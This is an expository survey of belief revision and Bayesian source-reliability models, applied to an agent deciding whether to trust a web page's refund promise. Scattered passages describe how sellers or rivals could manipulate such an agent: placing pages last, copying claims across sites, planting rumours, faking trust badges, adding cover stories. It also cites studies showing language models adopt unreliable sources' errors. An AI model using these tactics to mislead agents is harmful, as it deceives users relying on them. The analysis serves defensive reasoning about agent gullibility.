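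In an example from *Belief Revision I The AGM Theory* (2013), Sophia expects rain on Tuesday and sun on Wednesday, and believes that weather forecasts are never wrong. She then learns that the forecast is for rain on both days. On one way of filling in the details, she should keep her belief about Tuesday and give up her belief about Wednesday. She learned a fact about the forecast, and it affected her beliefs about the weather only because she believed that forecasts are reliable.

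The refund page works the same way if the agent starts with the belief base {s, s → ¬p, r → p}. The new sentence r → p means that if the page promises the refund, the seller will pay it. Together the three sentences imply ¬r, so the agent didn't expect to find such a promise. When it does find one, it has to revise by r, and to do so it must first contract by ¬r. There are three remainders, each missing one of the three sentences:

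{s, s → ¬p}, {s, r → p} and {s → ¬p, r → p}

If the agent picks {s, s → ¬p} and adds r, it believes that the page promises a refund and that the seller won't pay it. The agent has disbelieved the page without violating any AGM postulate, which answers much of the complaint that an AGM agent is gullible.

But the agent needs r → p, or something like it, before it can learn anything about refunds from the page. The postulates don't supply this sentence or determine how entrenched it should be. The agent has to get it from a rule that tolerates exceptions, because one known lie would refute a blanket rule that ticket sellers' pages are always right, and the agent could then no longer use that rule for any page.

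In Pollock and Gillies's theory, perception is the only input, and a report leads to a belief in several steps. Perception gives the agent a reason to believe that a page says p, and experience gives it a reason to believe that reports of this sort are generally true. Together these give it a defeasible reason to believe p, one that justifies the belief unless contrary information defeats it.

Contrary information can work in two ways. Complaints from customers who never received their money are evidence against p itself, which Pollock and Gillies call a rebutting defeater. If the agent instead discovers that the refund offer is sample text from the seller's website template, it has an undercutting defeater. The seller might still pay refunds, but the page is no longer a reason to think so. Pollock and Gillies use an undercutting defeater to argue against Success. A person who sees pink elephants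 and knows he is hallucinating should not conclude that there are pink elephants nearby.

They also hold that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step, so a clearly worded refund promise gives little support to p if pages of that sort are often wrong.

Boutilier and colleagues link reports to claims by having their agent rank how surprising each report would be in each possible world, a rough counterpart to assigning probabilities to reports. In their example, an agent sends one person several questionnaires that each ask for the person's salary. It starts out thinking that the salary is $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000, and that people usually exaggerate, either by $20,000 every time or by $10,000 on the first questionnaire and $10,000 more on each later one. If the first answer is $60,000, the agent concludes that the salary is $40,000 or $50,000. If the second is $70,000, it settles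 on $50,000, having learned from both answers without believing either.

A report can even be evidence against its own content. Suppose that people who earn $100,000 mostly leave the question blank, and that people who earn $90,000 answer "$100,000" more often than people who actually earn that much. Each answer of "$100,000" then makes an income of $90,000 more plausible. Similarly, the refund promise would be evidence against a refund if sellers who never pay made such promises more often than sellers who do.

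Success holds again in this model if the agent can never observe anything false. A weaker condition, which Boutilier and colleagues call credibility, is that a report of p is always less surprising where p is true than where it is false. Under this condition, an agent with no opinion about p will believe it after one report, and an agent that believes ¬p will switch to believing p after enough repetitions, provided it still considers p possible. That result assumes that each report depends only on the facts, not on earlier reports. The assumption fails if a hundred sites copy one press release, and an agent that counts the copies as separate reports may come to believe the claim only because it was copied.

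### Two pages that disagree

Agents read many pages in succession, but the original AGM postulates put few limits on sequences of revisions. They restrict what the agent may believe after one revision, but not its new ranking, which it needs for the next. In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued that the postulates therefore permit improper responses to sequences of observations, and added four more.

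These postulates apply to belief states, which include the ranking as well as the beliefs. E denotes a belief state, and Bel(E) denotes the beliefs in it. An earlier version applied to belief sets, and in that version DP2 contradicted AGM.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If p follows from q, then Bel((E∗p)∗q) = Bel(E∗q) | If the later claim implies the earlier one, the agent ends with the beliefs that the later claim alone would have produced. |
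| DP2 | If ¬p follows from q, then Bel((E∗p)∗q) = Bel(E∗q) | The same holds if the later claim contradicts the earlier one. |
| DP3 | If p ∈ Bel(E∗q), then p ∈ Bel((E∗p)∗q) | If the agent would believe p after learning q alone, it also believes p after learning p and then q. |
| DP4 | If ¬p ∉ Bel(E∗q), then ¬p ∉ Bel((E∗p)∗q) | If learning q alone would not make the agent believe ¬p, learning p first doesn't change that. |

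They rest on the idea that learning p should change how p-worlds compare with ¬p-worlds but not the order within each group. A p-world that was more plausible than some ¬p-world should also remain so.

Suppose the agent reads the seller's promise and then a page that denies it. To apply DP2, let q be ¬p. Since ¬p follows from itself, the condition holds, and

Bel((E∗p)∗¬p) = Bel(E∗¬p)

The agent ends with the beliefs that the denial alone would have given it. In the table of spheres, the agent began by believing that the seller is ordinary and won't pay. The promise leads it to conclude that the seller is unusual and will pay, and the denial takes it back to where it started. If it reads the same two pages in the opposite order, DP2 gives

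Bel((E∗¬p)∗p) = Bel(E∗p)

and the agent ends up believing that an unusual seller will pay the refund. It then buys the £100 ticket, whereas in the first order it would have bought the rival's for £80. The order of the search results has decided the purchase, and a seller who can get its page read last will win.

The Success postulate alone makes the agent believe the last page about the refund. Under DP2, the earlier page also has no effect on any of the agent's other beliefs. Applying DP2 repeatedly shows that ten promises followed by one denial leave the agent with the same beliefs as the denial alone, so the number of pages doesn't help either. Boutilier and colleagues call this an overwhelming bias toward the most recent observation.

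In an example from Pollock and Gillies, someone in a windowless room hears from Jones that it is raining and then from Smith, whom he trusts equally, that it isn't. He should stop believing that it is raining, but he shouldn't conclude that it is dry. An AGM agent that revises by each claim in turn can't suspend judgement, because Success requires it to believe whichever claim came last. The report reading avoids this problem because "Jones says it is raining" and "Smith says it isn't" are both true, so the agent can accept them in either order and then consider what they show together.

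DP2 can also destroy information that nobody has disputed. In *Parallel Belief Revision*, Delgrande and Jin (2012) describe someone who learns from a reliable source that Alice and Bob both went to a party, and later learns that Alice didn't go. The correction contradicts "Alice and Bob went", so by DP2 it cancels the whole report, and the person no longer believes that Bob went. In a more extreme version, an agent with no beliefs accepts a trillion facts as one long conjunction, then loses all of them when it learns that one is false. Delgrande and Jin propose letting an agent revise by a set of separate claims, so that the rest can survive if one proves false. They don't think the case against DP2 is clear-cut, though, because doubting that Bob went may be right if he and Alice are married.

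Other researchers think the four postulates allow too much. Jin and Thielscher, in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, point out that an agent can obey them all and still lose everything it has just learned as soon as it meets a contradiction. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, someone sees a strange animal that looks like a bird, notices that it is red, and then hears from an expert that it is a mammal. One revision method that satisfies all four postulates makes this person forget that the animal is red.

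Jin and Thielscher add a postulate of independence. If learning q alone would not make the agent believe ¬p, then an agent that learns p and then q should still believe p. This preserves the belief about the animal's colour. It doesn't apply to the two pages about the refund, where q is ¬p, because learning ¬p alone makes an AGM agent believe ¬p.

### The acceptance gap

Given a belief state and a claim, a fully specified AGM operator determines what the agent believes after accepting the claim, but not whether the agent should accept it. *Belief Revision* distinguishes two ways to understand observations. If the agent knows its observations to be true, it must accept them, but then it can never observe p and later ¬p about an unchanged world, so DP2 never applies. Yet such contradictory observations are common on the web. If the agent merely has some reason to believe its observations, it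 must weigh each new one against its existing beliefs and may reject it, so Success no longer holds in general.

The theory also leaves open how firmly to hold an accepted claim. Firmness can be measured as the degree of surprise of the least surprising world in which the claim is false. The method that Darwiche and Pearl used to illustrate their postulates gives a newly accepted claim the lowest firmness that still counts as belief. If the agent already believes the claim, reading it again changes nothing, so a second, independent page supporting the refund would leave the agent just as easy to dissuade. Friedman and Halpern see no good argument for this or any other choice of firmness. Some versions of the theory let the user attach a degree of firmness to each input, which helps if the user knows what degree to choose.

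Finally, K∗p does not include the source of p. For a given belief state, the result is the same whether the refund promise comes from an aviation regulator or an anonymous comment under an advertisement. An agent that revises by reports can distinguish the two sources only if its ranking already reflects how much it should trust each.

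## Revision rules that can refuse an input

An AGM agent cannot reject a claim. Logicians have proposed many revision rules that allow rejection, called non-prioritized because the input no longer takes priority over the agent's existing beliefs. Most of these rules still use AGM revision as a component but change which sentence the agent revises by or whether it revises at all.

The flight example shows how they differ. The agent believes that it is dealing with an ordinary ticket seller (s) and that an ordinary seller won't refund 90% of the fare (s → ¬p). It has just read a page that promises this refund (p).

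### Adding the claim before judging it

In semi-revision, the agent adds the input to its belief base and then restores consistency, either by dropping the input or by dropping some of its old beliefs. For a belief base A, the result is

A?p = (A ∪ {p})!

The exclamation mark stands for consolidation, which makes an inconsistent base consistent by removing enough of its more dispensable sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests doing this by contracting the base by a contradiction. The agent finds the largest consistent subsets of the base, picks the best ones, and keeps only the sentences they all share.

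After adding p, the agent holds {s, s → ¬p, p}, which has three largest consistent subsets:

{s, s → ¬p}, {s, p} and {s → ¬p, p}

If the agent picks {s, s → ¬p}, it refuses the promise and its base doesn't change. If it picks {s, p}, it gives up the rule about ordinary sellers. If it picks {s → ¬p, p}, it gives up its belief that this seller is ordinary. If it rates {s, s → ¬p} and {s → ¬p, p} as equally good, it keeps only the rule, which is in both, and has no opinion about the seller or the refund.

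External revision also adds the claim p first, but it can't drop p afterwards, because it contracts by ¬p and the agent can stop believing ¬p without giving up p. Semi-revision can drop p because it contracts by a contradiction, and p contributes to that contradiction as much as the two old beliefs do.

In semi-revision, the agent decides in a single step whether to accept an input p and which beliefs to give up for it, so the two decisions can't conflict as they can when the agent vets p in a separate step.

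The method needs a belief base because there is only one inconsistent belief set. An agent whose beliefs were contradicted by a refund and an agent whose beliefs were contradicted by a chemistry result would both have to consolidate that set, and would end up with identical beliefs.

### Protected beliefs and credible sentences

With a belief set K, the agent can decide whether to accept an input p before revising. David Makinson's screened revision, published in 1997, does this with a set X of potential core beliefs. The ones the agent holds, X ∩ K, are its core. If p is consistent with the core, the agent revises by p without giving up any core belief. Otherwise it leaves K unchanged.

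If the core contains only the rule s → ¬p, it is consistent with p, so the agent accepts the promise and gives up s because it must keep the rule. If the core contains only s, the agent accepts the promise and gives up the rule. If the core contains both, it implies ¬p, and the agent refuses the promise.

X can include sentences that the agent doesn't believe yet. A developer might put "this seller is licensed" in X to protect that belief once the agent acquires it. From then on, the agent refuses any input that contradicts the belief, so no screened revision can remove it. This works well if the agent learned about the licence from an official register. But if the agent believed the seller's own false claim, it will refuse the register's correction.

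Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility limited revision*, proposed a more general rule. It uses a set C of credible sentences, and its simplest form is

K∘p = K∗p if p ∈ C, and K∘p = K otherwise.

Grove's spheres give a natural way to choose C. We can draw a boundary around some of the spheres and call the worlds inside it credible. A sentence is then credible if it is true in at least one of those worlds. In the earlier table, the world where an unusual seller pays the refund is in sphere 2, and the world where an ordinary seller pays it is in sphere 3. If the boundary lies just outside sphere 2, the agent accepts p and concludes that the seller is unusual, but refuses the claim "this is an ordinary seller and it will refund 90%". If the boundary lies just outside sphere 1, the agent refuses p as well.

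The boundary limits how far-fetched a claim the agent will accept, which AGM revision never does.

### Doubting a claim or accepting part of it

A person who hears from a stranger that her train is cancelled may not believe it, but may stop being sure that the train will run. Two-level credibility-limited revision allows for this response. It uses a set C_H of highly credible sentences and a set C_L of less credible ones. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, give the definition:

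K⊙p = K∗p if p ∈ C_H

K⊙p = (K∗p) ∩ K if p ∈ C_L

K⊙p = K if p is in neither set.

In the middle case, the agent keeps only the old beliefs that would survive if it accepted p. The result is the same as contracting by ¬p, so the agent stops believing ¬p without starting to believe p.

Suppose p is in C_L and the spheres are as before. The agent began by believing that the seller is ordinary and won't pay, and accepting p would have led it to believe that the seller is unusual and will pay. It now allows both possibilities. It still believes the rule about ordinary sellers, but it has no view on whether this seller is ordinary or will pay.

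That is a sensible response to a strange offer, but an attacker can exploit it, because a source that can't get the agent to believe a lie may still get it to give up a true belief. A rival that wants to steer the agent away from a cheap airline could publish a rumour that the airline is about to stop flying. If the rumour is in C_L, the agent stops believing that its flight will take place.

In selective revision, the agent accepts a weaker claim than the one it read:

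K∘p = K∗f(p)

The function f turns each input into one of its logical consequences. Let f(p) be "this seller refunds some of the fare". The agent's old beliefs rule out only a 90% refund, so it can add f(p) without giving up any of them. It then believes that the seller refunds something, but not 90%. This isn't enough reason to buy the £100 ticket when a rival charges £80, because the £100 ticket is cheaper only if the refund is more than £20.

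If f leaves every input unchanged, selective revision is the same as AGM revision. If f turns a claim into a logical truth, the agent learns nothing, which amounts to refusing the claim. Credibility-limited revision is therefore a special case of selective revision, in which f leaves credible claims unchanged and turns all others into logical truths.

Selective revision is useful when a page makes several claims. The agent can accept the fare and the departure time but leave out the refund. Weakening a single claim, for example from "90% refund" to "some refund", works less well because it assumes that the source is exaggerating. A seller that exaggerates may well refund something, but if the seller invented the refund, both claims are false.

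Merging treats old and new information as equals. If K has a finite base, the agent can join the base's sentences into a single sentence k, and merging then requires k∗p = p∗k. In the example, k is equivalent to "this is an ordinary seller and it won't pay the refund". One very cautious way to merge k with p is to keep only what k and p each imply on their own, which is that the seller is ordinary or will pay.

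Merging is symmetrical, so a seller gains nothing by having its page read after the agent has formed its beliefs. But merging also gives one web page as much weight as everything the agent knew before. It seems better suited to combining several pages that the agent has equal reason to trust, a use that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

### What the postulates guarantee

Richard Booth and colleagues restated credibility-limited revision in 2012 with six postulates. Sauerwald (2024) explains each one in *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces*. Vacuity and extensionality are familiar from AGM, and the other four are in the table below.

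| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative success | p ∈ K∘p or K∘p = K | The agent either believes the claim or keeps exactly the beliefs it had. |
| Strong consistency | K∘p is consistent | The agent's beliefs never contain a contradiction, even if the input does. |
| More general claims | If p ∈ K∘p and q follows from p, then q ∈ K∘q | If the agent would accept a claim, it would also accept anything that follows from it. |
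| Disjunctions | K∘(p ∨ q) is K∘p, K∘q or (K∘p) ∩ (K∘q) | After learning "p or q", the agent has the beliefs that p would have produced, those that q would have produced, or those common to both. |

Relative success replaces the AGM Success postulate and requires an agent to either believe a new claim or keep all its old beliefs. Two-level revision violates relative success because an agent that suspends judgement does neither. Garapa and colleagues use a weaker condition, under which the agent either believes the claim or gains no new beliefs.

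Relative success only concerns what the agent believes, so a claim the agent refuses can still change its ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "improvement" operators, due to Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, which make a claim more plausible without necessarily making it a belief. The agent can then accept the claim more readily the next time it encounters it. This would let a newspaper report about the refund build on a promise the agent had refused earlier, but it would also let a seller get the promise accepted by publishing it on enough sites.

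Under the rule for disjunctions, C can contain "p or q" only if it also contains p, q or both. An agent that would accept "the refund is 80% or 90%" must therefore be willing to accept at least one of those figures on its own.

Vacuity causes the most trouble for an agent on the web because it requires the agent to accept any claim consistent with its current beliefs. Suppose the agent has no view on whether a seller is licensed, and the seller claims on its page that it is. Nothing in K contradicts this, so the agent believes it. Semi-revision and screened revision have the same weakness. An agent usually searches for things on which it has no firm beliefs, so these rules give it little protection against false claims it finds while searching.

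The definition of two-level revision avoids this problem. If a claim is in C_L and K doesn't contradict it, the agent's beliefs don't change, so it can leave the question of the seller's licence open.

Booth and colleagues also proved the main representation theorem. As Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2021) report in *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope*, it applies to agents whose beliefs are always consistent. It shows that an operator obeys the six postulates exactly when it works like the spheres with a boundary. The credible worlds must include every world the agent's beliefs allow. If an input is true in some credible worlds, the agent moves to the most plausible of these, and otherwise it keeps its beliefs.

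A related result shows that a set can serve as C if and only if it contains everything the agent believes, contains whatever follows from any one of its members, and satisfies the rule for disjunctions.

Like the theorems for AGM, these results allow foolish choices. Suppose the only credible worlds are the two in which the seller is ordinary, one where it pays the refund and one where it doesn't. The agent then obeys every postulate, yet it will believe that an ordinary seller pays 90% refunds as soon as it reads that claim, and no evidence can persuade it that this seller is not ordinary.

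### Claims that become credible with an explanation

Recent work has challenged the rule for more general claims. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* gives the example of someone who says that her five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today. A listener may well refuse to believe this, but might accept it together with the news that the King visited a local school. Such a listener would break the rule by accepting "the King visited the school and had lunch with the boy" but refusing "the King had lunch with the boy", which follows from it.

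A defender of the rule could say that the listener should have thought of the school visit, because the lunch is credible if there is a credible way for it to have happened, whether or not anyone has described it. This seems right for an ideal reasoner, which considers every possible world, but real reasoners often fail to think of an explanation until someone offers one.

Schwind (2025), in *Context-Based Belief Revision*, replaces the rule with weaker conditions. One is that if adding a detail to a credible claim makes it not credible, adding further details can't make it credible again. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* objects to this condition too. In its example, Bob's claim that he had lunch with the prime minister is not credible at first, but becomes credible if the prime minister visited his institute. It stops being credible if Bob adds that they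 also had dinner, but could become credible again if he explains that they made the dinner plans over lunch.

The paper's own proposal can be pictured as spheres with some rings marked impossible. The agent finds the nearest ring that contains a world where the claim is true. It accepts the claim if that ring is possible and refuses it otherwise. Rings beyond an impossible one can still be possible. Suppose that in the nearest world where the seller pays, it has no particular reason to, and that this world lies in an impossible ring. A world where the seller is a start-up that pays refunds to attract customers lies further out, in a possible ring. The agent refuses the bare promise but accepts "this is a start-up that refunds 90% to attract customers".

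The paper proves that operators of this kind are exactly the credibility-limited ones that use AGM revision for credible claims and whose set C meets certain weaker conditions. One such condition is that if two claims are credible, so is the claim that at least one of them is true.

This extra freedom is risky when the source may be lying. The promise and the start-up story together can't be more probable than the promise alone, because the promise is true whenever both are. A good cover story is also what a deceiver would add. In the royal example, the listener could check the school visit in a local newspaper. But if the seller's page supplies both the promise and the explanation, the agent has no independent support for either. The operators treat these cases the same because they don't represent where the explanation came from.

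AGM revision ought to be the special case of credibility-limited revision in which every claim is credible. But an AGM agent that revises by a contradiction ends up with inconsistent beliefs, which the strong consistency postulate forbids, so no AGM operator counts as credibility-limited if contradictions can be inputs. Sauerwald (2024) replaces strong consistency with two other postulates, so that the extended class of credibility-limited operators includes all AGM operators. This makes the theory tidier, but an agent that reads pages with contradictory small print is probably better off with strong consistency.

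### The same claim from a regulator and a scam page

The main objection to all of these rules is that they take no account of who asserts a sentence. In this respect K∘p is no better than K∗p. Suppose the seller promises a 90% refund on its page (p), and in another run the same claim appears on the website of an aviation regulator that has examined the scheme. The agent accepts p from both sources if p is in C and from neither if it isn't, so no choice of C lets it believe the regulator and doubt the seller.

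The other rules also don't take the source of p into account. Screened revision only checks whether the core rules out p. The function f weakens p by the same amount whoever said it, and semi-revision compares p with the old beliefs without a record of its source.

The second part of the objection is that the theory doesn't supply C, the core or f. A developer can't list every sentence that an agent should be willing to believe. Drawing a boundary around the agent's own spheres avoids the need for a list, but it makes credibility depend on what the agent already finds plausible. An agent with outdated beliefs would then refuse the most surprising news, however good the source. If a large airline collapsed last week, the agent might reject the official announcement and book a flight with that airline.

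C no longer makes a difference if a defender again treats each page as a report. The seller's promise and the regulator's confirmation then become different inputs, but the agent has no reason to refuse either, and it still has to work out what each report shows about the refund.

### Letting credibility change

One reply to the objection is that C can change. Sauerwald and colleagues study how the set of acceptable claims, which they call the scope, depends on an agent's current beliefs and so can change as the agent learns. In their example, an agent believes that Karl is a camel with one hump or two. It hears that he has two and accepts this. If it then hears that Karl has no hump, it may reasonably refuse to believe this, because it has already settled on an answer.

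Sauerwald and colleagues' "dynamic-limited" operators rank an arbitrary set of worlds, which need not include the worlds the agent currently believes possible. An agent can therefore refuse a claim, such as the seller's claim to be licensed, even though nothing it believes contradicts it. The researchers want this freedom partly because some of the agent's existing beliefs may have come from unreliable sources and may be unreasonable. A smaller set of worlds also takes less memory to store. The number of possible worlds grows from four with two independent sentences about a seller to more than a billion with thirty.

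Booth and colleagues had already proposed postulates for how the scope should change. Under one, if an agent is unwilling to accept a claim, accepting a contradictory claim should not make it willing. Another, adapted from the Darwiche–Pearl postulate DP2, applies when two claims contradict each other and the agent would initially accept either. Reading both should leave the agent with the same beliefs as reading only the later one.

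This second postulate brings back the problem of the last page. If the refund promise and its denial are both credible, the agent believes whichever it read last. Limiting what the agent can accept keeps out wild claims but doesn't help the agent choose between two credible pages that disagree.

Letting the scope change also does not answer most of the original objection. After reading a warning about the seller, the agent can remove p from its scope, but it will then also refuse p from the regulator. The belief state could include information about sources, but the input is still a sentence with no source attached.

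### Keeping a record of informants

Research on revision with several informants does attach a source to each claim. In *Modeling knowledge dynamics in multi-agent systems based on informants* (2010), Tamargo, García and colleagues store each belief as a sentence paired with the informant who supplied it. The agent also ranks its informants by credibility and uses this ranking to decide whether a new claim or the beliefs it contradicts should prevail.

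Suppose the agent learned from an online directory that this is an ordinary seller, and from a consumer guide that ordinary sellers don't give 90% refunds. It ranks its informants, from least to most credible, as the seller, the directory, the consumer guide and the regulator. To find out how well supported ¬p is, the agent looks for each minimal set of stored beliefs that implies it, called a kernel. The only kernel here contains both beliefs. Tamargo and colleagues take the cautious view that a kernel is only as credible as its least credible informant, so the support for ¬p has the rank of the directory.

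The agent refuses the seller's promise because the seller ranks below the directory, but it accepts the same claim from the regulator, which ranks above the directory. It must then remove something from the kernel, and it removes s because the directory is less credible than the consumer guide. The agent now believes that this is an unusual seller that pays refunds. No choice of C could produce these results.

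The ranking is separate from the beliefs, so the agent can change the ranking without rewriting its notes. If the agent learns that the directory lists anyone who pays, it can lower the directory's rank, which makes every belief that depends on the directory easier to overturn.

The method is less helpful when a new claim is consistent with what the agent believes, because the agent then adds the claim even if it comes from the least credible informant. The record shows that the belief came from a weak source, so a better source can displace it later, but the agent may already have acted on it, for example by buying a ticket.

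Ten equally credible informants also give a sentence no more support than one. Tamargo and colleagues show that the agent can keep only the most credible informant for each sentence and still reach the same conclusions about which beliefs are more plausible. Ignoring the extra informants protects the agent from a seller that copies its promise to ten websites, but it makes ten customers who each received a refund no more convincing than one.

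The model gives each informant one rank for all subjects, but a ticket seller is a good source on its own departure times and a poor one on whether it keeps its promises. The model also assumes a known list of informants, while a web agent constantly visits sites it has never seen, and anyone can set up a new one.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In Tamargo's (2012) thesis on the same subject, informants have their own interests and may be unreliable, and the agent need not be able to compare every pair of them. Tamargo, García and colleagues (2012) use formal argumentation, which compares arguments with counterarguments, to decide whether the agent should accept a claim for revision. *On the revision of informant credibility orders* (Tamargo, García and colleagues, 2014) lets the agent revise its ranking of informants when it receives information about their credibility.

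An agent that can revise its ranking can learn whom to trust, which partly answers the complaint that credibility comes from outside. But information about credibility also comes from a source. If one scam site vouches for another, the agent has to decide how far to trust the first before it changes the rank of the second. It needs an initial ranking to do this, and the quality of its later judgements depends on that ranking.

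The agent also has to decide whom to record as the informant. If a newspaper repeats the seller's promise, the 2010 model lets the agent record either the newspaper or the seller. Recording the newspaper gives the promise the newspaper's rank, even if the journalist only copied a press release. Recording the seller ignores any checking the journalist did.

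## How much a source's report counts as evidence

An agent can give each claim a probability between 0 and 1 and raise or lower it with each report. Probabilities let the agent account for how much more reliable a regulator is than a ticket seller, and whether ten satisfied customers should count for more than one. An agent that only ranks its sources can believe the regulator over the seller, but it can't represent the size of the difference or the number of people who agree.

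### The two numbers behind a report

Bayes' rule, which governs these movements, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is the same as odds of 3. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule,

odds of p after the report = odds of p before it × P(report | p) / P(report | ¬p)

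The upright bar means "given that". The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a positive medical test, it is the share of sick people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do.

A source's reliability on a claim p consists of two numbers, the chance that it makes the report if p is true and the chance that it makes the report if p is false. Suppose 2% of ticket sellers refund 90% of the fare, and p is the claim that a particular seller does. Of the sellers that give this refund, 90% promise it on their pages, and 5% of the other sellers promise it too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05, or 18. Seeing the promise on the seller's page therefore raises the odds of p from 1:49 (0.02/0.98) to 18:49, which is a probability of about 0.27.

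Counting sellers gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 sellers, 200 pay the refund, and 180 of those promise it. Of the 9,800 that don't pay, 490 promise it anyway. So 670 sellers promise the refund, and 180 of them pay it. When an agent reads the promise, the probability of a refund rises about 13-fold, from 2% to 27%, but the seller still probably won't pay.

A single accuracy figure, such as "right 98% of the time", can hide how much a source's report counts as evidence. A site that always answers "no" when asked about a 90% refund is right for 98% of sellers, but it would give the same answer whether or not it was true. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the agent learns nothing from it.

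Suppose an aviation regulator confirms half of genuine refund schemes and one in a thousand bogus ones. Its confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 500 and raises the probability that a scheme is genuine from 0.02 to 0.91. The regulator fails to confirm far more genuine schemes than the sellers' own pages do, but this matters much less than how rarely it confirms a bogus one.

A source's silence is also evidence. If a seller's page doesn't mention a refund, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, which lowers the probability of a refund to 0.002.

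Two agents that start with different opinions about refunds can still agree on the ratio. Some statisticians, including Richard Royall, hold that the ratio is the only part of this calculation that belongs in science, because it doesn't depend on anyone's prior opinion. That view is attractive when somebody has measured the ratio, as the makers of a medical test do in trials. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relatively few hypotheses imply a definite probability for the data by themselves. Nobody has run trials on most web pages, so an agent has to estimate the 0.9 and 0.05 from what it knows about similar sellers, and its estimates can be badly wrong.

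### Sources that choose what to say

The 5% figure might be fair if sellers made false promises only by oversight, such as leaving an old offer online, but scammers promise refunds to sell tickets. Suppose 58% of the sellers that don't pay are scammers who always promise a refund, and the rest promise one 5% of the time. The chance of the promise when p is false is then about 0.6. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the probability after reading the page is about 0.03, hardly more than before.

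The ratio depends on who writes pages like this and why, which the agent can't find out by studying the page more closely.

Deceivers can weaken other signs of honesty in the same way. If 80% of honest sellers and 10% of dishonest ones display a certain trust badge, the badge has a likelihood ratio of 8. Once agents start to rely on the badge, scammers have a reason to copy it, and if 80% of dishonest sellers come to display it, the ratio falls to 1. A sign remains useful evidence only while it is hard to fake, like an entry in the regulator's own register.

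A deceiver can also pick a lie that the agent is already inclined to believe. A report with a ratio of 1.5 raises the probability of a promised 90% refund to only 0.03, but it raises the probability of a more plausible claim, perhaps a 10% refund, from 0.4 to 0.5. This tactic seems to work on language models. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's errors more often when the errors match answers they already find plausible.

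If a source is always wrong, the agent can believe the opposite of what it says. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than a second. A listener takes this as a reason to prefer the second car. A source that always promises a refund when none is coming, and never when one is, has a likelihood ratio of 0, so its promise proves that no refund is coming. A source that decides by coin toss makes the promise half the time in either case, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its promise gives the agent no reason to change its belief.

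Believing the opposite of what a source says works best on yes-or-no questions. If a source that is always wrong says the refund takes three days, the agent can rule out three days but still doesn't know how long it takes. The source must also keep being wrong. A liar who notices that the agent reverses everything it hears can start telling the truth some of the time, and if he makes a claim equally often whether or not it is true, the agent learns nothing from it. Small language models don't seem to reverse what an unreliable source says. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* that these models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt gave its source an accuracy of zero.

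### When the agent is unsure what it read

So far the agent has been certain that the page makes the promise. But the offer may be in a blurred image, which leaves the agent only 80% sure that it says "90%" and not "9%". Ordinary Bayesian updating needs evidence that the agent is certain of. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule that doesn't:

new P(p) = q × P(p | E) + (1 − q) × P(p | ¬E)

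Here E is "the page promises a 90% refund" and q is the agent's new probability for E. The probability of a refund is 0.27 if the page makes the promise and 0.002 if it doesn't. With q at 0.8, the rule gives a refund probability of 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.002, or about 0.22. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* retells Jeffrey's own example, in which a gambler sees a very cloudy sky. She becomes more confident, though not certain, that the racecourse will be muddy, and so more confident that a horse called Mudrunner will win.

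q reflects the agent's uncertainty about what is written on the page. The likelihood ratio already accounts for the possibility that the seller is lying, so an agent that also lowers q because it distrusts the seller counts that distrust twice.

Jeffrey's rule takes q as given, much as AGM revision takes its input as given. If the agent looks at the image again and sets q to 0.6, the rule gives the same result as if it had never looked the first time. This is a new form of the last-page problem of the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. The agent has to choose a value of q that reflects both looks, and the rule doesn't specify how.

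Jonathan Weisberg's objection concerns news about the observation itself. Someone sees what appears to be a red jelly bean and later learns that the lighting is tricky. She should become less sure that the bean is red, although the same news would have made no difference before she looked. The agent is in her position if it reads "90%" in the image and then learns that its page reader often turns "9%" into "90%". Jeffrey's rule changes the probability of E but leaves every probability conditional on E or ¬E unchanged. If the quality of the page reader had no bearing on E beforehand, it has none afterwards, and the agent remains 80% sure. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, argues that the rule is not always safe even when those conditional probabilities should stay fixed, because some sequences of uncertain observations lead to foreseeable trouble even though none of the observations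 is misleading.

An agent can usually avoid Weisberg's problem by treating its page reader's output as the evidence. The reader's error rate is then part of the likelihood ratio, so the ratio changes correctly when the agent learns more about the reader's reliability. The agent then needs Jeffrey's rule only when it can't say what it observed but can say how confident the observation left it.

### Judging a source by its claims

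An agent seldom knows much about a site it has just found. It can learn a little from the claims themselves, because a source that makes a far-fetched claim is less likely to be reliable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modeled this inference, and Collins and colleagues tested the model on people. In the model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and makes reports that have no connection with the truth.

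Suppose the agent thinks the seller's site is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If the refund claim is true, the site will promise the refund with probability 0.75, because a reliable site is sure to make the promise and an unreliable one makes it half the time. If the claim is false, only an unreliable site makes the promise, so the probability is 0.25. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the agent's belief in the refund from 0.02 to 0.06. Its trust in the site changes much more, falling from 0.5 to 0.04, because a reliable site would promise the refund only in the 2% of cases where the claim is true, while an unreliable one does so in half of all cases.

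Expected claims instead raise the agent's trust in the source. If the site says it takes credit cards, which the agent already thought 90% likely, trust rises from 0.5 to 0.64.

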